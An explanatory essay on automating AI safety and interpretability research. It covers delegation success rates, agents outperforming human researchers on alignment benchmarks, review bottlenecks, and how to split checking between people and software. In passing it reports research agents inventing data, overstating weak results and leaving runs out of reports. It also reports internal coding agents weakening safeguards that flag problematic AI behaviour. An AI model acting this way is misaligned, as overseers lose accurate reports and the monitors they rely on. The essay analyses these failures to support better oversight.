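At a success rate of 79%, the expected human time is 1.13 hours, a saving of 62%. At 25%, it is 2.75 hours, a saving of 8%. If checking took 45 minutes, delegating tasks with a 25% success rate would save no time.

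For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, enough to pay for 16 hours of work at $150 an hour, though OpenAI's own costs may be lower. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the agents. In interviews, researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

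Time saved on tasks is not the same as faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

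### Agents against 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on a safety problem with a measurable answer. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again.

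The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

A method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a method that fails completely on one benchmark scores zero overall.

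The best methods closed 26–96% of the gap, according to Anthropic, and all ten beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

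Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 paid to one researcher for eight hours. The $960 excludes the cost of the GPUs and of the other models that searched the literature and monitored the agents.

The comparison favours the agents because they could see their scores and revise their methods, while the researchers submitted an idea once and never saw its score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so part of it is luck, as with the best probe in a large sweep. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat.

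The winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions on all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. With only 200 test prompts, the check on instruction following rejected a method only if the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be noise, but it's unlikely that all ten are, even though some of the runs shared a starting model. A search that relies on this check can rule out a collapse but may miss moderate damage.

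### Why interpretation is harder to automate

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier found, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents outperformed human researchers on another well-specified, measurable problem: training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

Training a probe to detect labelled attacks fits this description, but explaining what the probe detects usually doesn't, because no benchmark contains the right answer. An agent could write 150 explanations and keep the one with the highest detection score, but as the comparison with human experts showed, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate explanation.

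Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* also reports from experience that research agents have trouble deciding when they have finished and whether their answer is right. A software agent can edit its code until the tests pass, but an experiment has no equivalent test. Goodfire's agents tended to be too optimistic. One described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Others invented data when they could not get the real dataset, or accepted a perfect accuracy that came from a bug. Goodfire expected many of these problems to disappear with better models, but one of Epoch AI's more recent agents still left its repeated runs out of its report.

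An interpretation is easier to check when the answer is known from another source. Goodfire gave an agent an SAE for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, along with the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it for interesting features. The agent found a feature that human researchers had already reported, which responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA. Biologists know where these genes are, so anyone can compare the feature's activations with a map of the genome, but nobody has such a map for most concepts in a language model.

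Researchers can also create known answers by planting them, as they did for Pando and its $600 agent search. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay in favour of more automation, proposes training specialised AI assistants to answer questions about a model's internals and measuring progress by the accuracy of their answers. This works for questions that researchers can answer independently, such as what a model will do next. An assistant that answers those questions well may still be wrong about a hidden motive, which nobody can look up.

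### A 40-hour study

Suppose a probing study takes a researcher 40 hours. Defining the concept and deciding how to use the probe take four hours, and labelling, training, comparing, explaining and writing up take the other 36. If automation cuts those 36 hours by 95%, to 1.8, the whole study takes 5.8 hours and is 6.9 times as fast.

The researcher did not write the examples or watch the experiments, however, so errors that would once have been obvious now need a separate search. Suppose that reading a sample of the labels, going through the run log and rerunning the main test take eight hours. The total rises to 13.8 hours and the speed-up falls to 2.9. In general,

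speed-up = T/[h + (1 − s)a + r]

where T is the original time, h the hours that stay manual, a the hours automated, s the share of those hours saved and r the added review.

| Version of the study | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No added review | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Eight hours of review | 13.8 | 2.9 |
| Eight hours of review, automated steps take no time at all | 12.0 | 3.3 |
| Four hours of review | 9.8 | 4.1 |

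Once the automated steps are this fast, speeding them up further saves little time. Halving the review time would save more than removing the last 1.8 hours of supervision. Control tasks, baselines and agents that rerun the code, such as MechEvalAgent, can shorten review if they let the reviewer skip work rather than add another report to read.

Skipping the review saves eight hours now but may waste more time later. If one study in five contains a serious error that the review would have caught, and each such error wastes 40 hours of later work, skipping the review loses an average of eight hours per study, the same amount it saves. An error in a monitor that is already running could waste far more than 40 hours.

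### Disagreement about what automation can achieve

In the example, a researcher who worked only on these studies could finish about 2.9 of them in a 40-hour week and would spend 23 of those hours on review. Chenhao Tan described this situation when he called review the new bottleneck. Goodfire likewise calls human validation the main limit on how many experiments its agents can run.

Goodfire is less worried about a backlog of unreviewed experiments than about unreviewed code, because later code depends on earlier code, while unreviewed experiments don't stop anyone from working on related questions. That is true as long as nothing else uses the results. If a pipeline uses an unreviewed probe to label data for the next one, the second probe inherits its errors. Errors spread this way in mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results and withdrew three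 manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that same day, The Rundown AI reports. Mathematicians can at least have a computer check a formal proof, which isn't possible for an explanation of a feature.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has responded to the lack of clear answers by favouring problems on which it can measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda still defends curiosity-driven research, but recommends starting in a setting that is likely to be useful, setting a time limit and then checking whether the work is worth continuing. Measurable problems suit automation well because they give an agent something to improve. But some important questions have no measure yet. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare alignment failures often lack benchmarks,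 so their agents would have nothing to work on.

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped develop GPT-4's neuron explanations at OpenAI, is more hopeful that researchers can understand models in detail. In a 26,000-word post in October 2026, he argued that neural networks look tangled partly because researchers have misread them. His example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cars and cats. He concluded that it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If many confusing neurons have an explanation this simple, agents could search for millions of them, and perhaps make models understandable early enough for people to act on the findings.

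Chris Potts of Stanford University replied that the post is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the post misleads the public about the state of the field. There is no agreed way to measure that percentage, so it is best read as a judgement about how much work remains.

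The claim about the V shape is at least testable. An agent could show the network V shapes without cars or cats, and cars and cats without the V shape, and see which activate the neuron. Without such tests, a shared pattern is weak evidence, as the random directions in BERT showed. Even a clear result for one neuron in an old image network would be little evidence of how many parts of a language model have simple explanations. Automation would make it much easier to test many more parts, which would be a better way to settle the disagreement than more argument about a few examples.

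### Dividing the work

How much human attention a task needs depends mainly on how easily someone can detect an error and how much the error costs. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, C the time lost if the error gets through, and k the time the check takes. Checking the output saves time on average if

p × d × C > k

Suppose that 4% of feature explanations are wrong, and that a person spends three minutes checking each explanation and finds two-thirds of the errors. A check is worthwhile if an undetected error would waste more than 3/(0.04 × 2/3), or about 113 minutes. Few explanations in a catalogue of 131,072 features would waste that much time if they were wrong, but one cited as evidence that a model is safe almost certainly would.

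If a script can do the check, k is close to zero and the script should check everything. This covers much of the routine work, including duplicates, data splits, training and baselines.

Sampling makes sense when only a person can see the errors but few of them are serious. The inequality understates the value of sampling, because automated errors often have a common cause. If a badly worded prompt spoils 5% of 100,000 explanations, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly contain several of the spoiled ones. Correcting the prompt and rerunning the pipeline could then fix all 5,000.

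In the remaining case, later checks are unlikely to find the error, so d is close to zero. Under the inequality, checking is then not worthwhile even if an error would be disastrous, so a person should make the decision in the first place. For example, no test can determine whether a probe should detect lying or deception, or how many false alarms are acceptable for each attack caught.

| Work | How an error shows | Cost of missing it | Who should do it |
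|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting data, extracting activations, training probes | A script can detect it | Usually a rerun | Software |
| Control tasks, text baselines, random steering directions | A script can detect most faults | False confidence in a probe | Software |
| Choosing a probe | Poor score on untouched test data | A weaker probe | Software, using a scoring rule set by a person |
| Writing and labelling training examples | Someone reads them, or the probe fails on real data | A probe for the wrong concept | Software, with a person checking a sample |
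| Labelling disputed test examples | Often it doesn't | Every later score is misleading | People |
| Explaining features | Someone compares them with new texts | Small for most, large for a few | Software, with a sample and every important case checked by a person |
| Drawing conclusions about a model's safety | Someone reads the log and reruns key tests | Potentially very high | People, with help from agents |
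| Defining the concept and weighing types of error | No test can settle it | Affects all later steps | People |
| Changing a live monitor | Possibly only after an attack succeeds | Potentially very high | An agent can prepare the change, but a person approves it |

Anthropic already uses the arrangement in the last row for some engineering work. The Rundown AI describes how Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Approval matters even more when the agent is changing a system that monitors agents. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI, in an October 2026 incident report, said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent that can edit a probe's threshold can turn off the probe's alarms, so a person has to control that setting and the permissions that protect it.

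The amount of sampling should depend on recent results. If several random samples contain few errors, a team can check fewer outputs and spend the time saved on unusual or high-stakes cases. The team should return to larger samples whenever the prompt, labelling model or text source changes, because each change can introduce new errors.
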